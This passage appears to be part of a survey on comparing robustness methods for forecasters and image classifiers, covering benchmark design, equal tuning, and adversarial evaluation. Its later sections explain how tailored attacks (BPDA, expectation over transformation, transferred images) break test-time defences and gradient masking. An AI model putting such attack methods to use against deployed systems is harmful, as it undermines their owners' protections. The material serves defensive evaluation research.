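The classification gives good coverage of methods that change a forecast. Windmann and colleagues leave out monitoring and diagnosis because these do not alter the forecaster. An engineer responsible for the turbine might still want them included, since an alarm that identifies a stuck sensor can prevent a bad decision. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, include monitoring and diagnosis. They sort about 300 papers by safety strategy: making the model's design inherently safe, improving its performance and robustness, or detecting its errors while it runs. They intend the result partly as a checklist, so that a team that has worked only on training will notice it has no way to detect errors in use. Their scheme is less useful for deciding whether a customer can apply a method to a rented model, because it does not classify methods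 by access.

Both schemes apply once somebody acts on the alarm. If the operator connects the stuck-sensor detector to a model that estimates the missing reading, the combination is an input-level robustness method. If the detector instead triggers a switch to a human forecaster, the combination is an output-level method.

How much readers agree on a method's labels depends on how much they know about the version they are classifying. Windmann and colleagues state that their "assignments refer to the evaluated implementation", not to every method with the same name. This matters a lot for randomized smoothing, whose versions differ in both stage and access, so two readers could label it differently and both be right about the version they had in mind.

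A results table should therefore list each method's name and class, along with what was already trained when the method began, what it read from the model, and what it changed. With these facts, two readers would probably agree on how to label most cases, and a third could see why they disagreed on the rest. The drawback is that someone has to check a method's class again for each new implementation.

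Whether the classes predict anything depends on the question. They predict fairly reliably who can use a method, but this is largely true by definition.

The classes are much less informative about how well a method works. Adaptive robust loss and RevIN have identical labels, but on the benchmark's road-traffic data, adaptive robust loss lowered worst-scenario degradation by 0.007 on average and RevIN raised it by 0.267. The gap of 0.274 is almost as large as the widest gap between any two of the seven methods on that dataset (0.292).

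By contrast, some methods with different labels gave similar results. Adversarial training and randomized training differ in both model access and target. On air-quality data from Beijing, where noise and other wrong values did the most damage, adversarial training lowered degradation by 0.136 and randomized training lowered it by 0.146. On the traffic data, where stuck and missing readings did the most damage, they raised it by 0.023 and 0.011, respectively.

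Both of these methods alter the values of readings during training, and neither simulates gaps. Fault augmentation does simulate gaps, among other faults, and it lowered degradation on the traffic data by 0.025. This suggests that the kind of disturbance used in training may be a better guide to performance than any of the three labels. It can't fully explain the results, because ensembles and randomized smoothing lowered degradation on the traffic data by about 0.02 without training on any simulated fault. But it would be easy to add to the classification, and an operator who knows which faults to expect could use it directly.

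## The argument that unlike methods cannot simply be ranked together

Class is a poor guide to how well a method works, but Windmann and colleagues use their classes for something else, which is deciding what a comparison between two methods can show. In their view, adversarial training and a wrapper around a fixed model are not interchangeable, even if both face the same faults in the same test. They do not spell out the reasoning, but it might run as follows:

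1. An evaluator can credit a difference in score to a method only if the other possible causes of that difference are equal.
2. Methods of different classes usually also differ in their base model, the number of training runs, what their developers knew about the faults, the number of queries per forecast, or the need for permission to retrain.
3. A protocol that fixes only the data, the faults and the score leaves these differences in place.
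4. Therefore a shared score alone does not show which method is better.

The conclusion still allows comparisons between classes, as long as the evaluator accounts for more than the score. How much it matters in practice depends on whether the differences in the second premise are large enough to change a ranking.

### A harmful method that ranks first

Suppose two teams enter forecasters in a shared test on the turbine data. One team puts a wrapper around a small model, and the other retrains a large model with a robustness method. All the numbers are hypothetical:

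| Forecaster | Clean error | Fault-time error | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model with wrapper | 0.31 | 0.42 | 1.35 |
| Large model, retrained with the method | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1.70 |
| Large model without the method | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.60 |

If the organisers publish only the first two rows, retraining appears to beat wrapping by 0.08. But the third row shows that retraining did harm, because the same large model has a lower fault-time error without it. The second team ranks first only because it started with a better forecaster.

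Ranking by degradation would put the wrapped model first, but this would not show that the wrapper works either. The wrapper helps if the small model's fault-time error without it is 0.45, but does harm if that error is 0.40. To find out, the organisers would need a fourth row for the small model without the wrapper.

Real base models can differ by just as much. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports results on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In domain generalization, developers train a classifier on some of these styles and test it on a style it has not seen. The paper compares ordinary training with a method that also uses information about each image's style:

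| Model family | Small, ordinary | Small, with method | Large, ordinary | Large, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0% | 95.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| DINOv2 | 87.6% | 89.0% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| DINOv3 | 91.7% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 96.2% |

The method added at most 1.6 percentage points, while switching to the larger model added 3.6 to 8.5. The method also helped each large model less than the small one from the same family, so a developer with a large model should not expect the gain measured on a small one.

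The base model can even determine whether a method appears to work. On SensorFault-Bench's road-traffic data, the average benefit of fault augmentation came mainly from one architecture, PatchTST. Windmann and colleagues' detailed results show that augmentation lowered degradation by 0.174 for PatchTST but raised it by an average of 0.012 for the other four architectures. Two other random seeds gave the same pattern. This also weakens the suggestion that fault augmentation did well on this dataset because it simulates gaps.

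### Other differences behind a shared score

Fixing the base model removes only one of the causes in the second premise. The others can mislead in different ways:

| Difference | How it can mislead | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | More runs give more chances of a lucky result | Give the paired baseline as many runs |
| Knowledge of the faults | A method may have learned only the faults in the test | Keep the test faults out of training |
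| Queries per forecast | Averaging many forecasts can reduce error even without faults | Compare with an ordinary ensemble that uses as many queries |
| Permission to retrain | The best method may be unavailable to the reader | Report results separately for each level of access |

The first three can bias an estimate of how well a method works, while permission to retrain affects who can use the result without biasing the estimate.

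### When only the final result matters

A turbine operator might object that causes are irrelevant, because the retrained large model makes smaller errors than the wrapped small one and the operator needs good forecasts, not an explanation of them.

This is correct if those two systems are the only options. But the operator could also deploy the large model without the method, which would be cheaper and more accurate, and only a test that separates the method from the model would show this. The operator might also try the wrapper on the large model. If the wrapper lowers the small model's fault-time error from 0.45 to 0.42 and gives the large model the same reduction, the large model's error would fall from 0.32 to 0.29. The PACS results suggest that the gain could be smaller on a stronger model, so the operator would have to test the combination.

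Final scores are enough for choosing among finished systems, but building a better one also requires knowing which parts of the existing systems helped.

### Plotting cost beside robustness

An evaluator could plot each method's error during faults against the resources it requires, instead of sorting methods into classes. A reader could then rule out any method that requires more resources and is less accurate than another. The plot would treat a wrapper and a training method that both require a lot of resources alike, which seems fairer than separating them by label.

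Ranking unlike methods together works well when all users need the same amount of computation for training and prediction, but the balance between the two depends on how much someone uses the model. Suppose an ordinary training run takes two hours and a forecast takes 20 milliseconds. Adversarial training with seven inner steps would add about 14 hours to training, while randomized smoothing with 100 noisy copies would add 99 queries to every forecast. For one turbine with hourly forecasts, smoothing would add 4.8 hours of computation a year and take almost three years to exceed those 14 hours. For 100 turbines, it would add 482 hours a year and exceed them within two weeks.

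Combining training and prediction compute on a single axis would therefore require an assumption about how much the model will be used. Plotting them separately avoids this assumption, but lets a reader rule out fewer methods.

Permission to retrain is harder to plot, because a customer whose supplier refuses to retrain the model cannot make up for it with more computation. Knowledge of the faults is similarly hard to plot, since an operator with ten years of maintenance records can train on realistic faults, while the owner of a new turbine may have no records. An evaluator can mark such requirements with symbols on the plot, but doing so classifies the methods again.

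### Differences within a class

Methods in the same class can also differ more than methods from different classes. Ensembles and randomized smoothing have identical labels, but only ensembles may need extra training runs. In that respect, ensembles are closer to adversarial training, even though the two differ in all three labels.

A rule that allowed comparisons only within a class would therefore permit a comparison between methods that use very different amounts of training compute and forbid one between methods that use similar amounts. This is a good reason to reject the rule, but the first premise still holds, because unequal conditions can make any comparison misleading. The second premise should be only that methods often differ in these respects and that some of the differences can be predicted from their classes. The argument is more convincing as a claim about unequal conditions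 than as a claim about classes.

### Three questions a comparison can answer

Which conditions have to be equal depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Question | What to compare | Class differences that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method help this model? | The model with and without the method | Stage, because an ante-hoc method needs its own training run |
| Which method gives the most for equal cost? | Several methods on the same base model with the same budget | Stage and access, because they affect where the costs fall |
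| Which system should someone with given access deploy? | Every system that this person can build or buy | Access and stage, because they rule some methods out |

An evaluator can answer the first question about a method without considering any other method. In the hypothetical test, the answer for retraining is no, by a margin of 0.02. An evaluator can report such effects for methods of any class in one table, but ranking the effects is safe only if the methods share their base models, because a forecaster that loses little accuracy under faults leaves a method little to improve.

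The second question needs the strictest controls. The two teams' results cannot answer it, because the base models differ and nobody has recorded the budgets. The comparison should also include an ordinary model, with the extra budget spent on more careful tuning. Otherwise a method might get credit for gains that the extra computation would have given any model.

For the third question, the evaluator should remove every system the deployer cannot use, then rank the rest by their errors, whatever their class. An operator who owns the large model should use it without the method. A customer who can rent only the small model should find out whether the wrapper helps and ignore the large model's scores. Target usually matters less, though it could matter to a customer whose contract allows changes to the forecasts but not to the input readings.

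### How a fairness study built a common reference

Fairness researchers faced a similar problem when they compared methods that change training with methods that adjust a finished model. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found a way to compare the two fairly.

The methods they studied aim for equal error rates across groups of people. For a lender, this means approving the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group, and the same share of applicants who would not repay. A model's violation *r* is the largest gap between any two groups *a* and *b*:

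$$r=\max_{a,b,y}\left(\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=1\mid S=a,Y=y)-\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=1\mid S=b,Y=y)\right)$$

Here *Ŷ* = 1 means approval, *S* is the applicant's group, and *Y* is whether the applicant would repay. If the lender approves 80% of applicants who would repay in one group and 70% in another, the gap is 0.10. If it approves 10% and 6% of those who would not repay, the gap is 0.04. The violation is the larger gap, 0.10.

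The simplest method, post-processing, keeps a finished model's risk scores and chooses a separate approval threshold for each group. Researchers proposed it in 2016, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt identify two common errors in these comparisons:

- Researchers compared methods that used different base models, so a new method could look better because its underlying predictor was more accurate.
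- Researchers usually applied post-processing until the error rates were exactly equal, while other methods stopped at approximate equality, which costs less accuracy.

To correct the second error, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted violation. An evaluator can then compare post-processing with another method at the same violation, such as 0.05.

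They correct the first error with a step they call unprocessing. They take a model trained to be fair and choose new group thresholds that maximise its accuracy, with no fairness requirement. The resulting model is unconstrained but has the same underlying risk scores, and it can serve as the missing base model.

For example, suppose an ordinary model A has an accuracy of 83% and a fairness violation of 0.20, while a fairness-trained model B has 80% and 0.05. A is more accurate and B is fairer, so neither is clearly better. Unprocessing raises B's accuracy to only 81%, which suggests that A has the better risk scores. If post-processing A to a violation of 0.05 gives an accuracy of 81.5%, A is more accurate than B at the same level of fairness.

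Cruz and Hardt ran this comparison on a large scale. They used four standard types of model, alone and with five fairness methods, which gave 20 workable combinations. For each combination they trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings, or 1,000 models per dataset. Five datasets came from a US census survey and covered income, commuting time, health insurance, changes of address and employment. They tested these with four racial groups and again with two, then added a medical survey, making 11 evaluations and 11,000 models.

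In each evaluation, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one on validation data. They then post-processed that model to levels of violation 0.01 apart and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on separate test data. In all 11 evaluations, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every level of violation, within 95% confidence intervals.

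Fairness training may still have been useful. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing used a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt conclude that the method had produced better risk scores, and they suggest extra computation as one possible reason. That could explain the result for changes of address, where the winning method took ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary training. It is less convincing for commuting time and employment, where the winning method took longer, but by less than an order of magnitude. In either case, the study supports post-processing the most accurate model available, however it was trained.

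The finding also has limits. Earlier theory shows that post-processing is nearly optimal when a model's scores are close to the best possible, which is plausible for large tables of survey data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they acknowledge counterexamples. On the smaller medical dataset, the confidence intervals were wide, so a match there is weaker evidence. A lender also cannot use post-processing without knowing each applicant's group when it makes a decision.

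### What carries over to robustness

Cruz and Hardt ranked the fairness methods together even though the methods acted before, during or after training. A difference in stage therefore doesn't prevent comparison if the evaluator can build a common reference.

A paired baseline can be harder to build for robustness methods. Adjusting a few thresholds won't turn an adversarially trained forecaster back into an ordinary one, so the evaluator has to train the baseline separately.

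Developers can strengthen adversarial training by allowing larger perturbations, and smoothing by adding more noise. Stronger settings often raise clean error, the error when no fault is present. Comparing a mild version of one method with a strong version of another could therefore show only that their developers accepted different levels of clean error. It would be better to test each method at several strengths and compare fault-time errors at the same clean error.

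### What happened when everyone tuned equally

Unequal tuning can create false progress even when researchers use the same datasets. Every training method has settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose by trial and error. A researcher who tries 100 settings for a new method and one for the baseline will probably find an improvement.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested how much of the reported progress in domain generalization would remain if all methods were tuned and tested in the same way. Their benchmark, DomainBed, compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random settings per method for each test domain and ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the best specialised method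 averaged 67.2%. Under each of three rules for choosing settings, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They attribute this to a larger network, more data augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They add that the result does not refute the earlier papers, because some of the specialised methods might also improve with the same advantages.

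Tuning every method equally takes a lot of compute. *SWAD* (2021) puts DomainBed's total at 58,000 models, or about 4,142 per algorithm, which implies 14 algorithms instead of the original nine. The paper therefore used a smaller search for the methods it added. *Moment Alignment* (2025) cut the search from 20 settings to five for every method. It acknowledges that the methods may have performed below their potential but calls the comparison fair because all of them had the same limit.

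An equal number of trials can still favor simple methods. If a share *q* of a method's possible settings work well, the chance of finding at least one of them in *n* random trials is:

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Suppose 20% of settings work well for ordinary training, but only 5% do for a method with more settings to choose. Five random trials have a 67% chance of finding at least one good setting for ordinary training and a 23% chance for the other method. With 20 trials, the chances rise to 99% and 64%. Giving both methods the same small number of trials therefore tests how easy each is to tune as well as how good it can be. That is useful to an operator with little time, but less useful to a researcher who wants to know whether an idea works.

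### The rule for choosing settings

Evaluators also have to decide how to pick the best setting from the trials. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, show how much this choice can matter. The link between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains, so a classifier that relies on colour can fail on a new domain. IRM, a specialised method, looks for features that relate to the label in the same way in every domain.

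When the researchers chose settings using data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. Both comparisons treated the two methods equally, but IRM appeared to have no benefit in the first and led by almost 12 points in the second. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) explains that validation data from the training domains contain the same misleading pattern, so choosing settings with them favors models that rely on it. The paper argues that DomainBed may understate how well many methods perform for this reason.

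Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept choosing settings on the test domain as a valid benchmark, because developers normally lack data from that domain. They recommend that every method include its own rule for choosing settings, so that an evaluator can compare complete procedures. Choosing settings can also be a problem with sensor faults, because a search on clean data alone may reject a setting that slightly raises clean error but protects well against faults.

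### Later tests

More recent results are mixed. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an average gain of 2.4% over ordinary training on five benchmarks, from a method that changes the early stages of training.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, tested eight specialised methods on data that combine several signals, such as video and sound. They tried each method's default settings and ten random alternatives, training 7,402 networks. They describe the gains over ordinary training as marginal, but their figures are more favourable than that. One method, MOOSA, which adds training tasks such as predicting one signal from another, had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten comparisons where the models learned from several domains, by 1.0 to 8.3 points.

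The largest gain was in diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, where MOOSA scored 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%. Another method, MBCD, had the highest accuracy on kitchen videos with sound but the lowest on the motor data, slightly below ordinary training. Some gains therefore remained under equal tuning, but a ranking from one task may not hold on another.

Small differences can remain uncertain even in a carefully controlled test. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) compared a specialised method with ordinary training across 384 runs. Ordinary training did better on all four datasets, by 1.6 points on average, yet the paper does not claim a difference. Its main statistical test gives the probability of a result this consistent if the direction of each dataset's difference were random. Four datasets allow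 16 combinations of directions, and all four differences point the same way in two of them, so the probability cannot be lower than 2/16, or 0.125, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. SensorFault-Bench also has four datasets, so the same test would have the same limit there.

Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, tested methods both individually and in combination. They ran more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking and climbing stairs from phone sensor data, crossing four architectures with 13 training objectives, five ways of initialising the model and four architectural configurations. New objectives rarely beat ordinary training consistently. Among changes made on their own, those to the architecture gave the clearest gains. Combinations often did better than their individual parts, and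 some improved results by more than the sum of the separate gains.

A method that does little alone may be valuable alongside another, so a developer who kept only the top method from a ranking of individual methods could miss the best combination. Choosing well among trained models was also difficult. Napoli and Borin compared their selection rule, which used only the training domains, with a perfect choice made on the test domain. The rule achieved 53% of the possible improvement when the dataset changed and 26% when the phone's position on the body changed.

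## Comparisons when an attacker is present

To test for sensor faults, the evaluator can corrupt one set of histories, give it to every forecaster and measure the errors. A test for attacks cannot use the same corrupted histories for every forecaster, because the most harmful change to an input depends on the forecaster that receives it. The evaluator has to search for that change separately for each one, and a search that works well against one forecaster may work badly against another.

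Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Their usual score is robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still gets right under the worst permitted change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that this score can't feasibly be calculated exactly for networks of useful size. Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors.

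Suppose two classifiers each label 90 of 100 images correctly. By altering those images, an attacker could make classifier A mislabel 30 of its 90 and classifier B mislabel 50, so their robust accuracies are 60% and 40%. If the evaluator runs the same attack on both but finds all 30 harmful changes for A and only 20 of the 50 for B, the published scores will be 60% and 70%, which ranks the less robust classifier first.

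### Gradient masking

The standard search, projected gradient descent, follows the gradient towards higher error. A method can defeat this search by making the gradient zero, random or very hard to calculate, even though the harmful changes still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

The toy turbine forecaster that multiplies one wind reading by 2 shows how an added step can hide an error from a gradient-based search without removing it. At the true reading of 1.0 its squared error is 0.04, and the attacker may change the reading by up to 0.1. If the operator adds a step that rounds every reading to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to the reading no longer affects the forecast, so the gradient is zero. A search that starts at 1.0 stays there and finds an error of 0.04. But a reading of 1.1 still gives a forecast of 2.2 and an error of 0.16, as it did before the rounding.

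The standard correction for steps like this is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The evaluator runs the rounding step *g* as usual to get the forecast, but replaces it with a smooth substitute when calculating the gradient. The simplest substitute pretends that *g* changes nothing:

$$\nabla_X\,\ell(f(g(X)),Y)\approx\nabla_Z\,\ell(f(Z),Y)\Big|_{Z=g(X)}$$

In the example, this gradient is positive. Two steps of 0.05 take the reading to 1.1 and reveal the error of 0.16.

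Randomized methods need a different correction. If a system alters each image at random before classifying it, the gradient from one run shows how to fool that run, and the next run will be different. Expectation over transformation, or EoT, averages the gradient over *K* runs, where *t_k* is the random alteration in run *k*:

$$\hat{g}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_X\,\ell(f(t_k(X)),Y)$$

Averaging the gradient over 16 runs cuts its random part to about a quarter, but each step of the attack then takes 16 times as much compute.

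An attack designed to defeat a particular method is called an adaptive attack. "Tailored attack" is a clearer name, because "adaptive" also describes defences that adjust to each input. Evaluators usually assume that the attacker has the weights of the whole system, even when the method itself only needs to query the model.

### What RobustBench excludes

RobustBench is a set of public leaderboards for robust image classifiers. Its best-known leaderboard uses CIFAR10 and lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 levels. Every entry faces AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks:

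- two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and use different measures of error
- an attack that looks for the smallest change that turns the image into a chosen wrong class
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and needs only the classifier's scores.

Each attack tries only the images that survived the ones before it. A fixed sequence cannot cope with every kind of gradient masking, so RobustBench accepts only classifiers on which it should work:

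| What RobustBench excludes | Reason | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero | Gradient searches fail, and attacks without gradients are weaker | Rounding or quantizing the input |
| Classifiers with any randomness | Noisy gradients weaken attacks, and the same image can get different answers | Randomized smoothing, random input transformations |
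| Classifiers that run an optimization during prediction | Calculating gradients through the optimization is very difficult or expensive | Most input purification and test-time adaptation |

These three rules mainly exclude post-hoc methods, including many input-level wrappers, output-level smoothing, and model-level methods such as Tent. Adversarial training, ordinary ensembles and some post-hoc edits satisfy all three. For example, Robust Feature Inference changes the last layer once and then keeps it fixed, and Singh and colleagues report that it improved several of RobustBench's leading models. Because the rules exclude many wrappers, the top of the leaderboard cannot show that training works better than wrapping in general.

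Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard. They decided that reliable scores mattered more than accepting every defence, and promised to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded methods. The rules were still in place in May 2026. In their description of the benchmark's software, they write that excluded defences often make attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. They except methods with provable guarantees, such as randomized smoothing, from this criticism, so the ban on randomness excludes some methods that do work.

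AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a classifier even when the classifier satisfies the rules. One network on the leaderboard keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its developers claimed a robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack measured 18.50%. The main sign that this was still too high was that Square Attack lowered the score by more than 10 percentage points after the gradient attacks had finished. Square Attack uses less information than the gradient attacks, so it should not do so much better. Croce and colleagues therefore ran it from 30 starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now raises a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points.

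### A post-training method near the top

In April 2026, an adversarially trained network led RobustBench's CIFAR10 leaderboard with 73.71% robust accuracy. Its developers had added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network ranked 79th with 44.04%, below the 45.8% they had measured with their own 20-step attack.

Second place went to the same leading network with a post-hoc addition called MeanSparse. As *MeanSparse* (2024) describes, the method records the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of each channel of the network's internal features over the training set. It then inserts a step before every activation function that removes small variations around the mean:

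$$S(z)=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |z-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and *α* is 0.25, every value between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes 0.5. An attacker can no longer use changes within that range. But the step's gradient is zero there, so a gradient search may miss harmful changes that push a value out of the range.

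*MeanSparse* presents the method as an improvement on the best robust accuracy in RobustBench's rankings. The leaderboards report two scores for each entry, one from AutoAttack and one from the strongest attack anyone has run. For MeanSparse, the strongest was a tailored attack that used BPDA to get past the flat steps:

| Base model | Base, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | Base, strongest known attack | With MeanSparse, strongest known attack |
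|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, first place | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.71% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR10, fourth place | 71.07% | 72.08% | 71.07% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, first place | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.66% | 42.25% |

The last row comes from RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. Every row shows a gain of one to two points under AutoAttack but a loss under the tailored attack. MeanSparse would lead both leaderboards if they ranked entries by AutoAttack alone. AutoAttack's automatic warning did not mark any of these entries as doubtful, so the error was found only because someone tailored an attack to the method.

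MixedNUTS, which ranks sixth on CIFAR10, is another post-hoc method. It combines an accurate network with a robust one without training either further. Its accuracy is 95.19% on unaltered images and 69.71% under attack. No entry ranked above it exceeds 93.7% on unaltered images, so a user who expects few attacks might prefer MixedNUTS to the top-ranked entry.

Someone who expects bad weather but no attacker should not rely on any of these scores. In an example that accompanies RobustBench's software, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of heavily fogged CIFAR10 images, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. However, adversarial training helps on average across the benchmark's full list of natural corruptions.

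### Nine defences that adjust themselves

The ban on optimization during prediction excludes a large family of post-hoc defences. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) divides this family into two kinds. Input purification changes the image before passing it to a fixed classifier, usually in several steps that make it look less like an attacked image. Model adaptation instead changes the classifier's parameters or internal activations.

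The table covers nine recent defences, each tested on CIFAR10 with an attack tailored to it. For each defence, it compares the accuracy its developers claimed, the accuracy after the new attack, and the accuracy of the same classifier without the defence.

| Defence | Kind | Claimed | Re-measured | Base without defence | Prediction cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-ODE layer | Model adaptation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
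| Corrections to activations | Model adaptation | 34.5%* | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Counter-attack on the image | Purification | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | Purification | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Consistent labels for altered copies | Purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| One learned correction step | Purification | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | Purification | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
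| Contrastive purification | Purification | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Score-based denoising | Purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

\*Croce and colleagues' reproduction of the original test, with changes of up to 2 levels instead of 8. The developers had claimed about 50%.

Every robustness claim was too high, and four of the defences left their classifier less robust than it had been without them. Some of these losses are small. The counter-attack lost two points, or 20 images in a test of 1,000, and it made almost no difference on two other base classifiers (59.2% with and without it, and 45.2% against 45.0%). It is safer to conclude that these defences did not help than that they did harm.

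The other four defences that changed robust accuracy raised it, but each was applied to a very weak base model. AID-purifier trains a separate network to recognise attacked images, then makes each image look less attacked. It lowered robust accuracy from 49.3% to 43.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 18.2% on CIFAR-100, but raised it from 10.5% to 29.1% on a dataset of house numbers. In the study, every base model with robust accuracy below 11% improved, and none above 23% improved by more than 0.2 points. Croce and colleagues report that ordinary adversarial training achieves more than 40% on the house numbers.

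Score-based denoising has half the accuracy its developers claimed, but it raised an unprotected classifier's accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 33.7%. A customer who cannot retrain the classifier might value that gain, although each prediction would take 176 times as much computation. Someone who can retrain has better options, since even Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44% without the extra computation.

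### Why the original tests failed

Several developers of these defences had used AutoAttack and at least three had tried tailored attacks, but the tests fell short for different reasons.

For the neural-ODE layer, the developers attacked the base classifier with AutoAttack and tested the defended classifier on the resulting images. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool its target, and the base was already fairly robust, so most of the test images were unaltered. The defended classifier scored 60.9% on this test. Croce and colleagues instead used the most harmful version found for each image, even if it had not fooled the base, and the score fell to 52.2%. RobustBench lists a version of the same defence on a stronger base. It scores 71.28% under AutoAttack and 64.20% when attacks transferred from the base are included, compared with 66.56% for the base alone.

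The anti-adversary defence cannot correct a classifier's mistakes, except through rounding errors, because it changes the image to make the classifier more confident in its first answer. If the classifier calls a picture a cat with a probability of 0.6, the defence might raise this to 0.99 without changing the answer. If an attacker alters the picture so that the classifier calls it a dog, the defence makes the classifier more confident that it is a dog. Confidence close to 1 everywhere flattens the gradient, which explains the claimed accuracy of 79.2%. Under an attack that used only the predicted labels, accuracy was 66.6% with and without the defence. Adversarial images transferred from the base classifier lowered both to 63.7%.

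The defence based on consistent labels adjusts each image until the classifier gives similar answers for two altered copies of it. A plain BPDA attack would take the gradient only at the final, purified image. Croce and colleagues also averaged in the gradients at the intermediate images, ran the attack for 1,000 steps and reduced robust accuracy from 51.02% to 3.7%. In the original tests, a single-step attack had often done more damage than one with many steps, which was a sign that those tests were unreliable.

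Score-based denoising adds noise to an image, removes it over ten steps, repeats this ten times and averages the classifier's answers. In their strongest test, its developers had approximated the gradient with BPDA, but every step is differentiable, so the evaluators could use the true gradient. They took 10 attack steps and averaged 200 random runs at each, for a total of 2,000 gradient calculations per image. Each calculation runs the whole system, which takes 176 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction, so attacking one image takes at least as much computation as 352,000 ordinary predictions.

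The strongest attack was different for each defense: transferred images for the neural-ODE layer, labels alone for anti-adversary, gradients from intermediate images for consistent labels, and heavy averaging for denoising. These techniques already existed, but it was difficult to know which combination to use. A shared protocol with one fixed attack does not allow for that choice.

### Diffusion purification and the cost of attacking

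Later purifiers remove an attacker's changes with a diffusion model, which DDA also uses on natural corruption. Calculating gradients through the many denoising steps takes a lot of computation, and the gradients can vanish or explode. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, report that researchers now think the robustness of these purifiers has been overestimated, and cite two re-tests. Lee and Kim (2023) calculated gradients through a shorter substitute for the diffusion process. DiffAttack (2024) divided the process into segments to save memory, so it could attack longer diffusion processes.

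Yeh and colleagues alter each clean training image by taking one step in the direction that lowers the classifier's error, then train a purifier to produce the altered image instead of the clean one. Applying this to an existing purifier, DISCO, raised robust accuracy from 85.00% to 88.79% against AutoAttack run without taking the purifier into account, and from 47.37% to 56.34% against BPDA. The two tests used different classifiers, so they do not show exactly how much the stronger attack, BPDA, lowers accuracy.

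The full version adds a pair of diffusion processes, partly to increase the computation that tailored attacks need. This protects against attackers with little computing power, but it also complicates benchmarks, because an evaluator who runs out of computing power cannot tell whether the defence resists attack or was not attacked hard enough. A test of such a defence should therefore report how much computation the attack used and whether robust accuracy was still falling when the attack stopped.

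### DRIFT and attackers who do not know about the defence

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, make the attacker's gradients disagree instead of hiding them. DRIFT puts a random ensemble of four small learned filters in front of a fixed classifier. EoT works by averaging over such randomness, and the average is useful only if the gradients through different filters point in similar directions. Guesmi and Shafique measure this agreement by the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients *g_i* and *g_j* through two filters:

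$$\Gamma=\left(\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}\right)^2$$

An agreement of 1 means the gradients lie along the same line, and 0 means they are at right angles. Training lowers this agreement while keeping the classifier's predictions on clean images correct. DRIFT is a white-box method because it needs gradients through the classifier, although it acts on the input and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged.

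In one set of tests, the attacker had the classifier's weights but did not know about the defence. On ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet classifier and AutoAttack, DRIFT scored 74.30%, the diffusion purifier DiffPure scored 67.01%, and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, scored 14.29%.

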